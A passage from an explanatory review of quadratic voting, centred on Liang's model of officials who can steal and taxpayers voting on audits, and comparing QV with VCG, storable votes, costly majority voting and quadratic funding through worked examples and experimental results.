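Suppose p is 0.3, θ is 2, and ten officials could take $100 each. The theft would cost the taxpayers $2,000, so the taxpayers' expected values sum to 0.3 × $2,000 = $600. The officials' values sum to −$1,000. The total is −$400, so QV tends to reject the safeguard, although it is actually worth $2,000 − $1,000 = $1,000 to the town.

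With 1,000 taxpayers, and a rule under which a lead of one vote gives a 73% chance of winning, the first-order conditions give these results:

| | Theft possible | Theft impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers' votes for | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Officials' votes against | 9.7 | 0 |
| Chance that the safeguard passes | 2% | 99.7% |
| True total value | +$1,000 | $0 |

Only the first case matters for efficiency, so expected inefficiency is 98%. (The formula Liang prints for it gives the chance that the safeguard passes, but the accompanying text correctly describes it as the chance that it fails.)

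A larger electorate doesn't help. Extra taxpayers would only divide the same loss among more people, and their votes would still add up to 5.8. If there were 100 times as many people on both sides, each with the same amount at stake, the safeguard would pass only 0.04% of the time when theft was possible. Lalley and Weyl's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that people know their own values. A poll wouldn't help either, although it did when voters were unsure how popular a bypass was. Even a poll that measured everyone's willingness to pay perfectly would find a total of −$400.

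Under majority rule, taxpayers vote for the safeguard because it might help them and can't hurt them. If they outnumber the officials, it always passes. In other equilibria, taxpayers vote against it because none of them can change the result alone. Liang sets these aside, since no taxpayer could ever gain by voting that way.

#### Beliefs about a tie

The two sides also disagree about how likely a close result is. Liang compares this disagreement to the underdog effect. In the example, an official who can steal puts the chance that one more vote will be decisive at about 1.9%. A taxpayer puts it at 0.8%, because there is a 70% chance that the officials do not oppose the safeguard, in which case it will pass easily. Liang concludes that QV gives the officials too much weight when theft is possible.

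This widens the gap much more if taxpayers just multiply the safeguard's average value to them, 60 cents each, by 0.8%. They would then buy about 2.4 votes in total instead of 5.8. But a careful taxpayer would notice that a vote is more likely to be decisive when officials are fighting the safeguard. If a taxpayer's vote is decisive, there is a 74% chance that theft is possible, so the safeguard is worth $1.48 to them on average. When the safeguard is free, this inference exactly cancels the effect of the lower chance of being decisive, which is why the votes still divide in the ratio of 600 to 1,000. But the inference is difficult, and taxpayers who fail to make it would lose by more.

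### When each rule does better

QV does better than majority rule if p is above 1/θ and the officials outnumber the taxpayers. Suppose 1,000 officials could each steal $1 from a group of 900 taxpayers, θ is again 2, and p is 0.6. The taxpayers' expected values sum to +$1,200, against −$1,000 for the officials. When theft is possible, QV gives the safeguard a lead of about 3.3 votes and a 97% chance of passing, while majority rule rejects it by 1,000 votes to 900.

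Liang's condition comes from first-order conditions, which don't rule out a very large purchase by one voter. If the same $1,000 were split among only ten officials, one of them could gain by spending about $49 on seven votes, usually enough to defeat the safeguard. So p above 1/θ is enough only if no single official has a lot at stake.

Majority rule succeeds in the first example because taxpayers can support a free safeguard without knowing whether they need it. Voting is harder when the right choice depends on the facts. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) considers landlords and tenants voting on a housing tax that might raise or lower rents. Each voter has a rough indication of the tax's effect, and voters with the same interest can coordinate.

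In one of their examples, 75% of people receive a sign that rents will rise when rents will in fact rise, and 50% receive the same sign when rents will fall. The larger group's best plan gives 60% of its votes to the option it would prefer if it knew the facts, whether rents will rise or fall. Since the smaller group can put all its votes on the other option, the larger group needs more than five sixths of the electorate to be sure of winning. With a smaller share, no pair of plans is stable, because one group can always gain by changing its votes in response to the other's. Deng and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, no voting rule would solve the problem if the larger group's share is below a second threshold, which is sometimes lower than the first. Majority rule therefore does not always resolve conflicts between groups with incomplete information.

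### A village that has to pay for audits

Most safeguards cost money, so a useless one also does harm. In Liang's main numerical example, a village of 2,493 taxpayers and 7 officials is building a road and votes on whether to spend another $500 on auditing, shared equally among all residents. There is a 50% chance that the officials can steal from the project. If they can and the village doesn't pay for more auditing, they take $109 each, or $763 in total, and the road is worth $1,969 less to the taxpayers.

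Most of the figures come from Benjamin Olken's field experiment on village roads in Indonesia, which raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%. Olken estimated that an audit cost $500, reduced theft by $468 on average and made the average road worth $1,213 more. Liang uses theft figures from villages whose head didn't face an election within two years, where audits had less effect. The 50% chance that an official is honest is partly a guess. About a quarter of the officials in the experiment used more materials than Olken thought necessary, and Liang assumes that another quarter were also honest but needed fewer materials than Olken estimated.

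| | Theft possible | Theft impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the values residents expect | −$279 | +$484 |
| True total value of more auditing | +$706 | −$500 |

The taxpayers can't tell whether theft is possible, so they expect a net benefit of about $486 from more auditing either way. The officials would lose $764 from it if they could steal, but only their $1.40 share of the cost if they couldn't. The sum of expected values is therefore negative when theft is possible and positive when it isn't, which is the wrong sign in both cases.

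Liang finds three equilibria under QV. Efficiency here is 100% minus expected inefficiency.

| | Cheap contest | Everyone opposes auditing | Costlier contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per taxpayer | +0.0002 | −0.0002 | +0.0040 |
| Votes per official who can steal | −0.15 | −0.02 | −1.49 |
| Chance of more auditing when theft is possible | 0.02% | 0.003% | 0.17% |
| Chance of more auditing when theft is impossible | 99.97% | 0.03% | Almost 100% |
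| Efficiency | 0.02% | 41.46% | 0.10% |

In both contests, the village almost always pays for more auditing when the auditing is useless and almost never when it is needed. Always paying for it would be 58.5% efficient, and never paying for it would be 41.5% efficient. Majority rule would probably lead the village to always pay, because an audit costs each taxpayer 20 cents and theft costs them 39 cents on average. The village would do better to let any one resident decide, even an official, than to use QV.

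In the cheap contest, the seven officials together spend about 16 cents to protect a theft of $763. Taxpayers still have a reason to support auditing, because they lose much more from theft than from an unnecessary audit. In the costlier contest, the taxpayers buy about ten votes and the officials slightly more than ten. When theft is impossible, the taxpayers' lead is so large that one more vote would not change the result. Each taxpayer can therefore ignore the risk of causing an unnecessary audit and think only about theft.

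When everyone opposes auditing, the reasoning is reversed. The vote is then closer if the officials are clean, since they have less reason to oppose an audit. A taxpayer whose vote mattered would probably cause a useless audit, so it makes sense to vote against one. (Liang's table gives the chance that theft is possible, if a taxpayer's vote is decisive, as 0.746. The votes in the same table imply about 0.075, so the decimal point seems to be in the wrong place.)

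These equilibria require taxpayers to act alone. In either contest, if two of them agreed to buy 0.35 more votes each, they would usually win the audit when theft was possible. This would cost each of them about 12 cents for an expected gain of more than 25 cents. Officials who expected such agreements would buy more votes, which Liang's model doesn't cover. Liang also chose the sharpness of the voting rule rather than estimating it, to make the vote reasonably accurate while keeping an equilibrium like the one in a small game that people later played online. The village example shows how badly QV can do with plausible amounts of money at stake, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

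#### Other conflicts of this kind

Liang expects a similar problem with tax reforms meant to close loopholes used by the rich. The people with the most to lose also know best which reforms would work, and they would fight hardest against those that would raise more money than expected. Gun control may be another case, since potential criminals know best whether a law would deter them.

The officials' power also depends on whether people buy votes with money or use voice credits. With money, the officials can buy as many votes as the theft makes worthwhile. With credits, an equal budget for everyone limits how many votes they can cast. If everyone in the town with ten officials had 100 credits, the officials could cast at most 100 votes between them, and 1,000 taxpayers could match that by spending a hundredth of a credit each. Liang therefore considers credits less risky, but they protect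 the taxpayers only if the better-informed side is small and taxpayers are willing to spend credits on something they may not need.

### Why honest officials cannot prove it

When theft is impossible, officials and taxpayers share an interest in avoiding a $500 audit that would find nothing. An honest official would like to tell taxpayers that theft is impossible, but a dishonest official would say the same, so taxpayers have no reason to believe either of them.

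Honest officials can't pay to be believed here, because such a signal works only if it is worth buying for honest people and too expensive for dishonest ones. In the village, avoiding an audit saves an honest official 20 cents and a dishonest one more than $109, so a dishonest official would make any payment that an honest one would. Posner and Weyl had suggested that QV would do better than majority rule when voters' interests partly overlap and their information differs, and Liang presents this case as a counterexample.

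Other voting rules share this difficulty. Liang also considers an election between two candidates, each of whom may be corrupt, when only the candidates know. An honest winner would get the legal benefits of office, and a corrupt winner would get those plus whatever they could steal. Both types want to win, so if a rule favoured candidates who said they were honest, they would all say so. Charging for votes makes this worse, because a corrupt candidate with three times as much to gain would buy three times as many votes. Without outside evidence, the best any rule can do is give honest and corrupt candidates the same chance of winning.

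If several people know the truth, the organiser can compare their reports. Liang describes a rule that punishes anyone who calls the government clean when another informed person calls it corrupt. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is a conspiracy in which all the corrupt officials report that the government is clean. The rule also requires the organiser to know who is informed.

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* instead proposes paying people for accurate forecasts made before a quadratic vote. An official who could steal $109 might accept a larger reward for predicting the theft. But someone must later check whether the forecast was right, which is hard when thieves hide what they take. A rewarded official might also still be able to steal.

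#### What voters can learn from a defeat

Taxpayers might learn something from the result. Corruption was costing Colombia an estimated $17 billion a year when the country held a referendum on seven anti-corruption measures in 2018. None received enough votes to pass. One would have ended parole for people convicted of corruption. If convictions were common, ending parole would deter theft, and corrupt officials would have good reason to fight the measure. If convictions were rare, it would cost money and achieve little, and the same officials would hardly care.

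Suppose voters had decided on the seven measures by QV, and only corrupt officials knew which would work. The officials would concentrate their votes against the most effective ones. Taxpayers could then infer that the defeated measures were the ones they needed, and try again to pass them at the next election. But Liang points out that some honest, well-informed taxpayers may also buy votes against measures that waste money. Other taxpayers might then be unable to tell whether a measure lost because it would work or because it wouldn't. If the informed taxpayers can't convince everyone else, a good measure might never pass. Combining all seven measures into one proposal would stop officials from singling out the best ones, but voters would have to accept the useless ones too.

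### Who would put the audit to a vote

Taxpayers may prefer to have no vote on auditing if a vote under QV would leave them worse off. Liang adds a stage in which every resident decides whether to propose more auditing, and the village votes if at least one person does. In the cheap contest, taxpayers lose an average of 49 cents each if the village votes and 39 cents if it doesn't, so they have no reason to propose more auditing.

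Officials might instead propose it to profit from the refunds. Each voter's payment is refunded to the other voters, so a person can profit from a contentious proposal without caring about its outcome. In a group of three, someone with no interest in the result receives half of what each of the other two spends, and gains by setting them against each other. In the village, refunds are much too small for this. Even in the costlier contest, payments total about $15, or 0.6 cents per resident.

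Liang describes an equilibrium in which no official makes the proposal either. If one did, taxpayers would take it as a sign that theft was impossible and would not spend enough on votes to make the proposal profitable. The village therefore never votes on more auditing. It avoids paying for useless audits but does nothing about theft, so efficiency is 41.5%. That is much better than either contest but worse than always paying for more auditing. The equilibrium depends on nobody outside the model wanting more audits. An auditor looking for work would want them, but Liang notes that the auditor in this example doesn't live in the village.

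### An experiment with groups of three

Liang tested a small version of the game online with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short paid tasks, and a related forum. In each round, the computer randomly made one member of a three-person group the official and the other two taxpayers. The official had a 50% chance of being able to steal, and only the official knew whether theft was possible. An audit took 2 points from each person. If theft was possible and there was no audit, the official gained 6 points and each taxpayer lost 8.

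The groups made two separate decisions in each of 20 rounds, one by majority rule and one by QV, and received the payoffs from both. Under QV, each person could spend up to 8 whole points, and a coin toss broke ties. Each group then chose by majority vote which rule to use for another 20 rounds.

In the equilibrium Liang calculated for QV, officials who can't steal abstain, and officials who can steal spend either 2 or 4 points against the audit. Each taxpayer spends 1 point in favour 58% of the time and otherwise abstains. Spending 2 points buys 1.4 votes, enough to beat one taxpayer but not two, so officials who can steal usually win. Under majority rule, the taxpayers should always vote for an audit.

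| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Group payoff per round, QV | −7.256 | −6.205 |
| Group payoff per round, majority rule | −6 | −6.280 |
| Audits under QV when theft was possible | 26% | 54% |
| Audits under QV when theft was impossible | 91% | 77% |

In the ten groups that completed the first 20 rounds, payoffs were slightly higher under QV than under majority rule, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.88). If everyone had played the equilibrium, the chance of such high payoffs under QV would have been less than 1%. Three of the nine groups that finished the experiment chose QV for the later rounds, although theory predicted that none would. With so few groups, the true share that would choose QV could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

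#### Generosity or mistakes

Some officials seem to have been generous. In 10 of the 101 rounds in which they could steal, they bought votes for auditing themselves. On average, officials who could steal cast a net 1.0 votes against the audit instead of the predicted 1.7. They spent almost as much as predicted, 2.8 points instead of 2.9, but some of those points bought votes for the audit. They also spent unevenly, which bought fewer votes in total because each extra vote costs more than the last.

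Generosity can't explain how officials voted when they had nothing to steal. In 35 of 99 such rounds, they paid for votes in favour of an audit that would cost all three people 2 points and help nobody. In another 15, they spent more than 2 points to prevent an audit that would have cost them only 2, although this saved the other players points. One participant who chose QV wrote that the group would have earned more points by using more votes, but paying for votes only moved points between members.

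Mistakes would also have improved the results. If everyone had played at random, so that audits happened half the time, the group payoff would have averaged −5.5, which is better than both the predicted and the actual payoff under either rule. The equilibrium under QV was so bad that almost any random departure from it was likely to help.

Most of the improvement over the prediction came from the taxpayers, who cast 0.87 votes each for auditing instead of the predicted 0.58. Liang calculates that 69% of the improvement would have disappeared if the taxpayers alone had followed the equilibrium, compared with 18% for officials who could steal and 17% for those who couldn't. The extra votes led to more audits when audits were needed, but each taxpayer would have earned about a point more per round by following the equilibrium.

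Liang also fitted a statistical model in which people tend to choose better-paying options but make mistakes, and may care about the other players' payoffs. The estimated concern for others was 0.0012, where 1 means caring about others as much as oneself, with a standard error of 142. Including this concern hardly improved the model's fit, so mistakes alone explain the data about equally well, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule generosity out.

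People did not move closer to the equilibrium with practice. The amount they could have gained by switching to it rose slightly over the 20 rounds, though the trend was not statistically clear. On average, switching would have earned a person only about two cents more per round. Larger payments might have led people to think harder about their choices.

#### Playing again with the same people

The same three people stayed together throughout and saw the vote totals after each round, so an official who accepted an audit could hope that the others would do the same when they became the official. If everyone had cooperated to hold audits only when theft was possible, the group would have lost 3 points per round instead of about 6, and everyone would have shared the gain over time. Liang suggests this as a reason for the officials' restraint, but the experiment didn't test it against groups whose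 members changed every round.

In most governments, officials and taxpayers don't regularly swap roles. A permanent official has less reason to return a favour, so a test in which the official never became a taxpayer would be closer to the village. The test would also need larger groups, because each vote has a large effect among three people, and Liang's most worrying result concerns big electorates in which taxpayers buy tiny fractions of a vote.

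The experiment in *Quadratic Voting with Asymmetric Information about Policy Effects* (Liang, 2020) was smaller than planned. Liang registered a plan for 14 groups to play this game and another 14 to play a game about pollution, in which only a factory owner knew whether cleaner equipment would cost 2 points or 8. The dissertation reports only the first game. Four participants dropped out, and nine groups finished with all three members. Liang found no sign that people left because their group was doing badly, but four departures are too few to test this reliably.

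## Quadratic voting compared with other rules, in theory and in experiments

Liang compared QV only with majority rule, but economists have devised several other rules that account for how much people care. Some give stronger guarantees than QV when voters know their own values, but are easier to defeat in other ways.

### Taxing voters who change the decision

Clarke's tax on voters who change the decision is one of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rules, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each voter reports a value, and the proposal passes if the reports add up to more than zero. A voter pays only if the decision would have been different had that voter reported zero, and the payment equals the net loss that the change caused the other voters.

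Suppose three neighbours vote on planting a tree in a shared garden. Maya would pay $50 to have it, and Leo and Tom would each pay $20 to avoid it. If they report these amounts, the total is +$10, so the tree wins. Without Maya's report the total would be −$40, so she pays $40. Leo and Tom pay nothing, because neither of their reports changes the result.

Maya can't gain by lying. Any report above $40 gets her the tree for the same $40 tax, and with a lower one she would save $40 but lose a tree worth $50 to her. If the tree were worth only $30 to her, she could still win by claiming $50, but she would pay $40 for it. Leo could block the tree by claiming a loss of more than $30, but he would then pay $30 to avoid a loss of $20. Each of them does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Voters therefore don't need to guess how close the result will be, and the underdog effect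 disappears.

Maya's $40 tax has to leave the group because, if Leo and Tom shared it, Leo could gain by overstating his loss. If he claimed $29 instead of $20, the tree would still win, but Maya's tax would rise to $49 and Leo's share from $20 to $24.50. Majority rule would have rejected the tree and missed a net gain of $10. VCG achieves that gain, but the group loses the $40 collected in tax. Weyl cites several studies in which the money lost this way was often greater than the improvement over a simple majority vote.

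Collusion is a worse problem for VCG. If Leo and Tom each claim a loss of $100, the total is −$150, and it would still be −$50 if either claim were removed. Neither claim changes the decision alone, so they block the tree without paying anything. Leo has no reason to betray Tom, because if he reported honestly, the tree would still lose and he would still pay nothing. One person with two accounts could defeat VCG in the same way. Under QV, colluders have to pay for their votes, and in a balanced vote each can gain by secretly buying fewer.

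VCG can also require large payments. A voter who reports a value of $10,000 must be able to pay up to that amount, and people who know they can't pay have a reason to exaggerate and then default. Weyl calls the results of early laboratory tests "disastrous".

Honesty also doesn't help when people don't know what an option is worth to them. In Liang's example of the free safeguard against theft, the taxpayers' honest reports would total +$600 and the officials' −$1,000, so VCG would reject a safeguard worth $1,000 to the town.

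### Charging for expected harm

In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed a way to keep voters' payments within the group. Under their *expected-externality* mechanism, voters pay for the harm their report would do to others on average, even if it does none this time.

Suppose Maya shares the garden with only one neighbour, whose value for the tree is equally likely to be −$60, −$30, +$30 or +$60. Her report of $50 changes the decision only if the neighbour's value is −$30, in which case it harms the neighbour by $30. The chance of this is one quarter, so she pays the expected harm of $7.50, whatever the neighbour's value turns out to be. The organiser can give the money to the neighbour, who can't increase it by exaggerating.

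However, the organiser has to know the odds to set the charge. If the organiser wrongly believed that −$30 had a probability of one half, the charge would be $15. Maya expects to gain only $12.50 from the cases in which her report matters, so she would report less than $30. A neighbour's $30 objection would then block the tree, although it was worth $50 to Maya. If voters disagree about the odds, the right charge isn't defined.

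QV approximates this mechanism when the electorate is large and neither side is favoured to win. Doubling a report roughly doubles the chance that it changes the decision, and also doubles the average harm when it does, so the expected harm is four times as large. The exact multiple of v² depends on the number of voters and the spread of their values. But if the organiser gets the multiple wrong, everyone buys more or fewer votes by the same factor, so QV doesn't need this information.

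The expected-externality mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion when one option is expected to win. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters and values between −$100 and +$200, the total is about +$500,000. Two opponents could each report a loss of $333,000. Neither report would change the result alone, so both charges would be close to zero, but the two reports together would reverse it. The organiser could reject reported losses above $100 here. More generally, Weyl warns that limits on reports sacrifice some efficiency when a few people care enormously, or leave the rule open to collusion by slightly larger groups.

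### Majority rule when voting takes trouble

John Ledyard showed in 1984 that majority rule can also reflect how strongly people feel, without anyone paying for votes, if voting takes some effort and people are free to abstain.

Suppose people would pay between $0 and $10 to avoid the trouble of voting, with every amount equally common, and one vote has a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding the result. A person with $1,000 at stake then expects to gain $1 by voting, so 10% of such people vote, compared with 1% of people with $100 at stake. If 100 people with $1,000 at stake face 900 people with $100 at stake, the smaller group wins by 10 votes to 9 on average, which is the right result because it has $100,000 at stake in total and the larger group has $90,000.

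The trouble of voting imposes a total cost on each group that rises roughly with the square of the number of votes it casts. Among 100 people, the 10 who mind voting least bear a total cost of about $5, and the 20 who mind it least bear about $20, so doubling the votes quadruples the cost. Unlike payments under QV, this cost is lost because nobody receives a refund.

Eguia and Xefteris describe a proof by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that voluntary majority voting maximises total value in very large electorates. The result requires that the cost of voting can be as low as zero and is unrelated to which option a voter prefers. It fails if the lowest possible cost is above zero. In that case, Krishna and Morgan suggest making voting easier so that the lowest cost falls to zero.

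The proof also implies that almost nobody votes. In an electorate large enough that one vote had a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding the result, only 0.1% of the keen people and 0.01% of the mild ones in the example would turn out. In real elections, many people vote out of duty or habit. If half of each group did so, the keen side would lose by about 55 votes to 455. Ledyard doubted that the model approximated reality well, because turnout in large elections rarely falls towards zero.

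### Which results a price on votes can produce

Lobbying and campaigning also let people gain influence at a rising cost, so Eguia and Xefteris treat them as forms of vote buying. As described earlier, they prove that a price with an elasticity of κ near zero votes in effect raises each person's willingness to pay to the power 1/(κ−1). They also prove that vote buying can produce only this kind of result if the price is the same for both sides, buying nothing costs nothing, and the cost of an extra vote rises from zero. A society that wants to raise willingness to pay to a power ρ therefore needs an elasticity of 1 + 1/ρ.

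This rules out some reasonable aims. For instance, a city might want nobody's value to count for more than $100, but it couldn't achieve that by making the price rise steeply after the fifth vote. People in a large electorate buy far fewer than five votes, so someone with $1,000 at stake would still buy ten times as many under QV as someone with $100 at stake.

The theorem holds for almost every distribution of values and wealth, provided people's circumstances are independent of each other's. It covers only what people would pay, so it doesn't guarantee that they know what effects the options will have.

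### Storable votes

Weyl concludes that, of the efficient rules economists have proposed, only QV is plausibly practical. Alessandra Casella devised *storable votes* with a more modest aim, to improve on majority rule without using money. Voters face several issues at once and can move votes from issues they care little about to ones they care about more. Votes trade off linearly, so casting two votes on an issue uses up twice as much of a voter's supply as casting one.

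Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, use a simple version in which each voter has one ordinary vote on every issue and one bonus vote to add to any one issue. A single bonus vote is enough because, in a large electorate with independent values, voters with several would do best to put them all on one issue.

For K issues and a bonus vote worth θ ordinary votes, the gain over tossing a coin, divided by the gain under majority rule, is

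(K·E[v] + θ·E[v_max]) / ((K + θ)·E[v]),

where E[v] is the average strength of preference on an issue and E[v_max] is the average on the issue a voter cares about most. The formula compares the average strength of preference behind each vote under the two rules. Suppose there are four issues, and strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, and the average for a voter's most important issue is 0.8. Four votes with an average of 0.5 behind them and one with 0.8 give an overall average of 0.56, so storable votes gain 12% more than majority rule.

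E[v_max] is higher than E[v] unless everyone cares equally about everything. Outside that case, this version always improves on majority rule if, as the formula assumes, neither side of any issue is the favourite beforehand and supporters and opponents care equally on average. Casella's work with Andrew Gelman extends the result to several other cases.

Under a linear price, where votes move between issues one for one, people put everything on one issue. Someone who values one issue at 80 and another at 79 puts the whole bonus vote on the first, whereas with QV credits they would divide their votes almost equally. But Casella and Sanchez point out that there was no theory of how people would vote in equilibrium with QV credits on several issues. The usual argument for credits assumes that a vote is equally likely to be decisive on every issue.

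### A laboratory test with private values and real money

Goeree and Zhang tested QV against majority rule with 250 people in Zürich, in ten groups of three and twenty groups of eleven. In each round, the computer gave each person a preferred option, A or B, and a value for it, which was 10 points with a probability of three quarters and 70 points otherwise. People gained their value if their option won and lost it if the other did. Each person therefore had a true private value and, because the researchers exchanged points for money, a real stake in the outcome. Average earnings were 43 Swiss francs, including 15 for taking part.

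Under QV, people could buy up to ten votes, and each received the average of the others' payments. The groups of three and half of the groups of eleven paid two thirds of a point times the square of the number of votes they bought. The other groups of eleven paid half as much. Everyone used both rules for 20 rounds, and each group then chose one by majority vote to use for another 20.

In the table, efficiency is 0% for a coin toss and 100% for always choosing the option with the larger total value. The figures for majority rule assume that people never vote against their own interest, which is reasonable because fewer than 1% of votes did so.

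| Group | Groups that chose QV | Efficiency observed under QV | Efficiency expected under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 4 of 10 | 93% | 79% |
| Eleven people, lower price | 9 of 10 | 85% | 71% |
| Eleven people, higher price | 9 of 10 | 89% | 71% |

Only about 61% of the people in the larger groups voted for QV, but because each group decided by majority, 18 of the 20 groups chose it. People who had earned more under QV were more likely to vote for it. In the groups of three, some participants complained that others could free-ride by buying nothing, which is more obvious when there are only two other people. Support was also weak among the groups of three in Liang's experiment on theft by officials, where three of nine chose QV.

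QV did better mainly when a few people with high values faced a majority with low values. Majority rule always gets such cases wrong, while QV got about three quarters of them right, weighted by the stakes. Its remaining mistakes came largely from people with low values buying too many votes. In the groups of three, people with low values should have bought one vote and people with high values five, but on average they bought 1.6 and 4.4. A model in which people overestimate their chance of deciding the outcome fits these purchases well.

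Goeree and Zhang also prove that in a large electorate with no favourite, almost everyone can expect to do better under QV than under majority rule. The expected gain for a voter with value v is proportional to

(|v| − σ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the values. People who care little gain from the refunds, and people who care a lot gain from their extra influence. Only those whose value is exactly typical gain nothing. The amounts are tiny in large groups. With 10,001 voters who gain or lose their value, as in the experiment, and a standard deviation of $1, someone with no preference gains about two fifths of a cent.

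The laboratory results only partly matched the theory. In groups of both sizes, people with low values did better than they would have under majority rule. People with high values gained in the groups of three, but in the groups of eleven they broke even at the lower price and lost at the higher one, because others bought more votes than the theory predicted.

This is the best experimental evidence for QV, but it comes from conditions that especially favour the rule. Neither option was the favourite, and voters knew how values were distributed and did not have to work out what an option was worth.

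### Four California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test QV and storable votes. They asked about four propositions that might appear on the state ballot, concerning bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. People first said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them. After exclusions, 306 people then used storable votes and 313 used a simplified form of QV.

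The simplified form required no arithmetic with squares. People could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, each on a different proposition. These weights are close to what people would get by splitting four credits equally under the quadratic rule, which allows four votes of weight 1, three of 1.15, two of 1.41 or one of 2.

The participants brought their own opinions, so the researchers did not control their values. Those opinions may also have depended on guesses about what the propositions would do, so this was not a pure private-values test. The stakes were real but small. For each proposition that passed in the experiment, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working in its favour.

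All three rules gave the same results on all four propositions. The closest result under QV was on the immigration measure, which lost by 124.6 to 124.4. To find out how often the rules would differ, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from their participants for each group. They also combined the two groups and simulated voting under three assumptions about people's behaviour.

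| Combined group, average over the simulations | Majority rule | Storable votes | QV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain over a coin toss | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | None | 18% | 34% |
| Share of those electorates in which total value fell | – | 14% | 13% |

The differences in the first row were not statistically significant. The simulations also somewhat overstate how well the two rules perform, because people's actual choices were less systematic. When the researchers used those choices instead, total value fell in 36% of the electorates in which QV let a minority win, and in 28% of those in which storable votes did.

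Many participants concentrated their influence too much. Under QV, 40% cast the single heaviest vote, although only 24% should have done so given their points. In the simulations, QV worked better when each person also had an ordinary vote on every proposition, which made QV more like majority rule.

Everyone had 100 points, so this measure of "total value" counts a person who cares passionately about all four propositions the same as one who barely cares about any.

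### Quadratic surveys

Researchers have also used QV to measure opinions rather than make decisions. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 3,200 American voters on ten national policies, such as a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. Roughly a third rated the policies on a seven-point Likert scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". Another third used QV to divide 100 credits among the policies, and the rest did both. The credits were hypothetical and the answers decided nothing, so nobody had a strategic reason to exaggerate, free-ride or guess what others would do.

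People took about 30 seconds longer with credits than with the scale, and changed their answers five times on average rather than once. Among those who used both, 13% expressed strong views on at least eight policies with the scale, compared with 7% with credits. This difference is partly arithmetic, because four votes on each of eight policies would take 128 credits.

Quarfoot and colleagues also asked which issues people wanted more information about so that they could take action. People with strong views were equally likely to ask for it under both methods, at about 42% for those strongly in favour. But the number of votes people bought showed differences in strength within this group, and those who bought more were more likely to ask. Ticking a box to request information is weak evidence of what people would really do. Some people may also have bought votes on issues that didn't matter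 to them just to use up their credits, since surprisingly few bought no votes on an issue.

*I can show what I really like* describes two more randomised online experiments, one on public opinion and one on the design of a user interface. It argues that QV surveys can show more accurately than a Likert scale what people would choose when resources are limited. In a follow-up, the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) tested which part of the method mattered. Its preliminary results showed no significant difference from the Likert scale when people had a fixed budget but a linear price, or a quadratic price but no budget. This suggests that both parts are needed, though the follow-up may have missed a real difference.

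### A budget vote in Colorado

In 2019 the Democratic members of the Colorado House of Representatives used a quadratic rule to help choose among spending proposals. According to Eguia and Xefteris, more than $40 million was at stake. The requests totaled about $120 million, so the members had to set priorities.

The stakes were far higher than in any of the experiments, and the vote showed that politicians were willing and able to use QV for a real decision. It can't show whether they decided better than they would have by majority rule. Testing this would require a second vote under majority rule and a separate measure of how much each member cared about each proposal. The members also belonged to the same party and worked together, so they could make deals that Lalley and Weyl's theorem excludes. And they may have disagreed about which programmes would work as well as about which they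 wanted, so the vote didn't test QV under private values.

### Quadratic funding

*Quadratic funding* is a related rule for deciding how much to spend on something from which everyone benefits. People contribute money, and an outside fund tops up the total to

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √c_N)²,

where c_i is what person i gives. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which the outside fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project receives only that $100.

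Vitalik Buterin and two co-authors, who proposed the rule, showed that it leads to the efficient amount if people know one another's preferences. Write S for the sum of the square roots. An extra dollar from person i raises the funding by S/√c_i. If an extra dollar of funding is worth m_i to that person, they keep giving until

m_i × S/√c_i = 1, so m_i = √c_i / S.

Adding this up over everyone gives S/S = 1. An extra dollar of funding is then worth exactly one dollar to the group, so no other amount would be better.

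Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, show that quadratic funding usually fails to give a project the efficient amount when people don't know how much others value it. Suppose two people would use a piece of software, and funding of F dollars is worth β × ln F to each of them. The efficient funding is then the sum of the two βs. Everyone knows that the first person's β is 100. The second person's β is equally likely to be 10 or 200, and only that person knows which.

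| Second person's β | Efficient funding | Funding in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $110 | $84 |
| 200 | $300 | $352 |

The first person has to choose one contribution for both cases, so it is too small in one and too large in the other. The loss is only about $4 in either case here, but Freitas and Maldonado find numerically that inefficiency grows with the number of people and with the uncertainty about how much they will give.

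The rule provably remains efficient only in special cases. In one, funding of F is worth 2β√F to each person. Each person's best contribution is then β² regardless of what others give, so it doesn't matter that people can't predict others' contributions.

Unlike quadratic funding, QV becomes more efficient as the group grows, even though voters don't know one another's values. QV decides between two options, so small errors in the vote total matter only when the result is close. Quadratic funding sets an amount of funding, so any error moves it away from the right amount.

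The most recent field evidence also concerns funding. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) studied a variant of the standard funding rule, adjusted for social ties between contributors. Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, used the variant for a year and a half. The researchers report that it made funding fairer and more efficient than the standard rule did but still falls short of the best result in many situations, and they suggest using the same idea in QV. The contributors gave real money, but nobody assigned or observed their true values, so any estimate of efficiency depends on a model of those values.

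### The rules side by side

The table compares rules for choosing between two options. "Proof" means a mathematical result under stated assumptions, and "examples" includes approximate calculations such as Weyl's. Percentages show expected inefficiency, which is 50% for a coin toss. A blank cell means none of the work discussed here settles the question.

| Rule | Private values | Unequal beliefs about how close the vote is | Common goal, uneven knowledge | Opposed interests, uneven knowledge | Collusion |
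|---|---|---|---|---|---|
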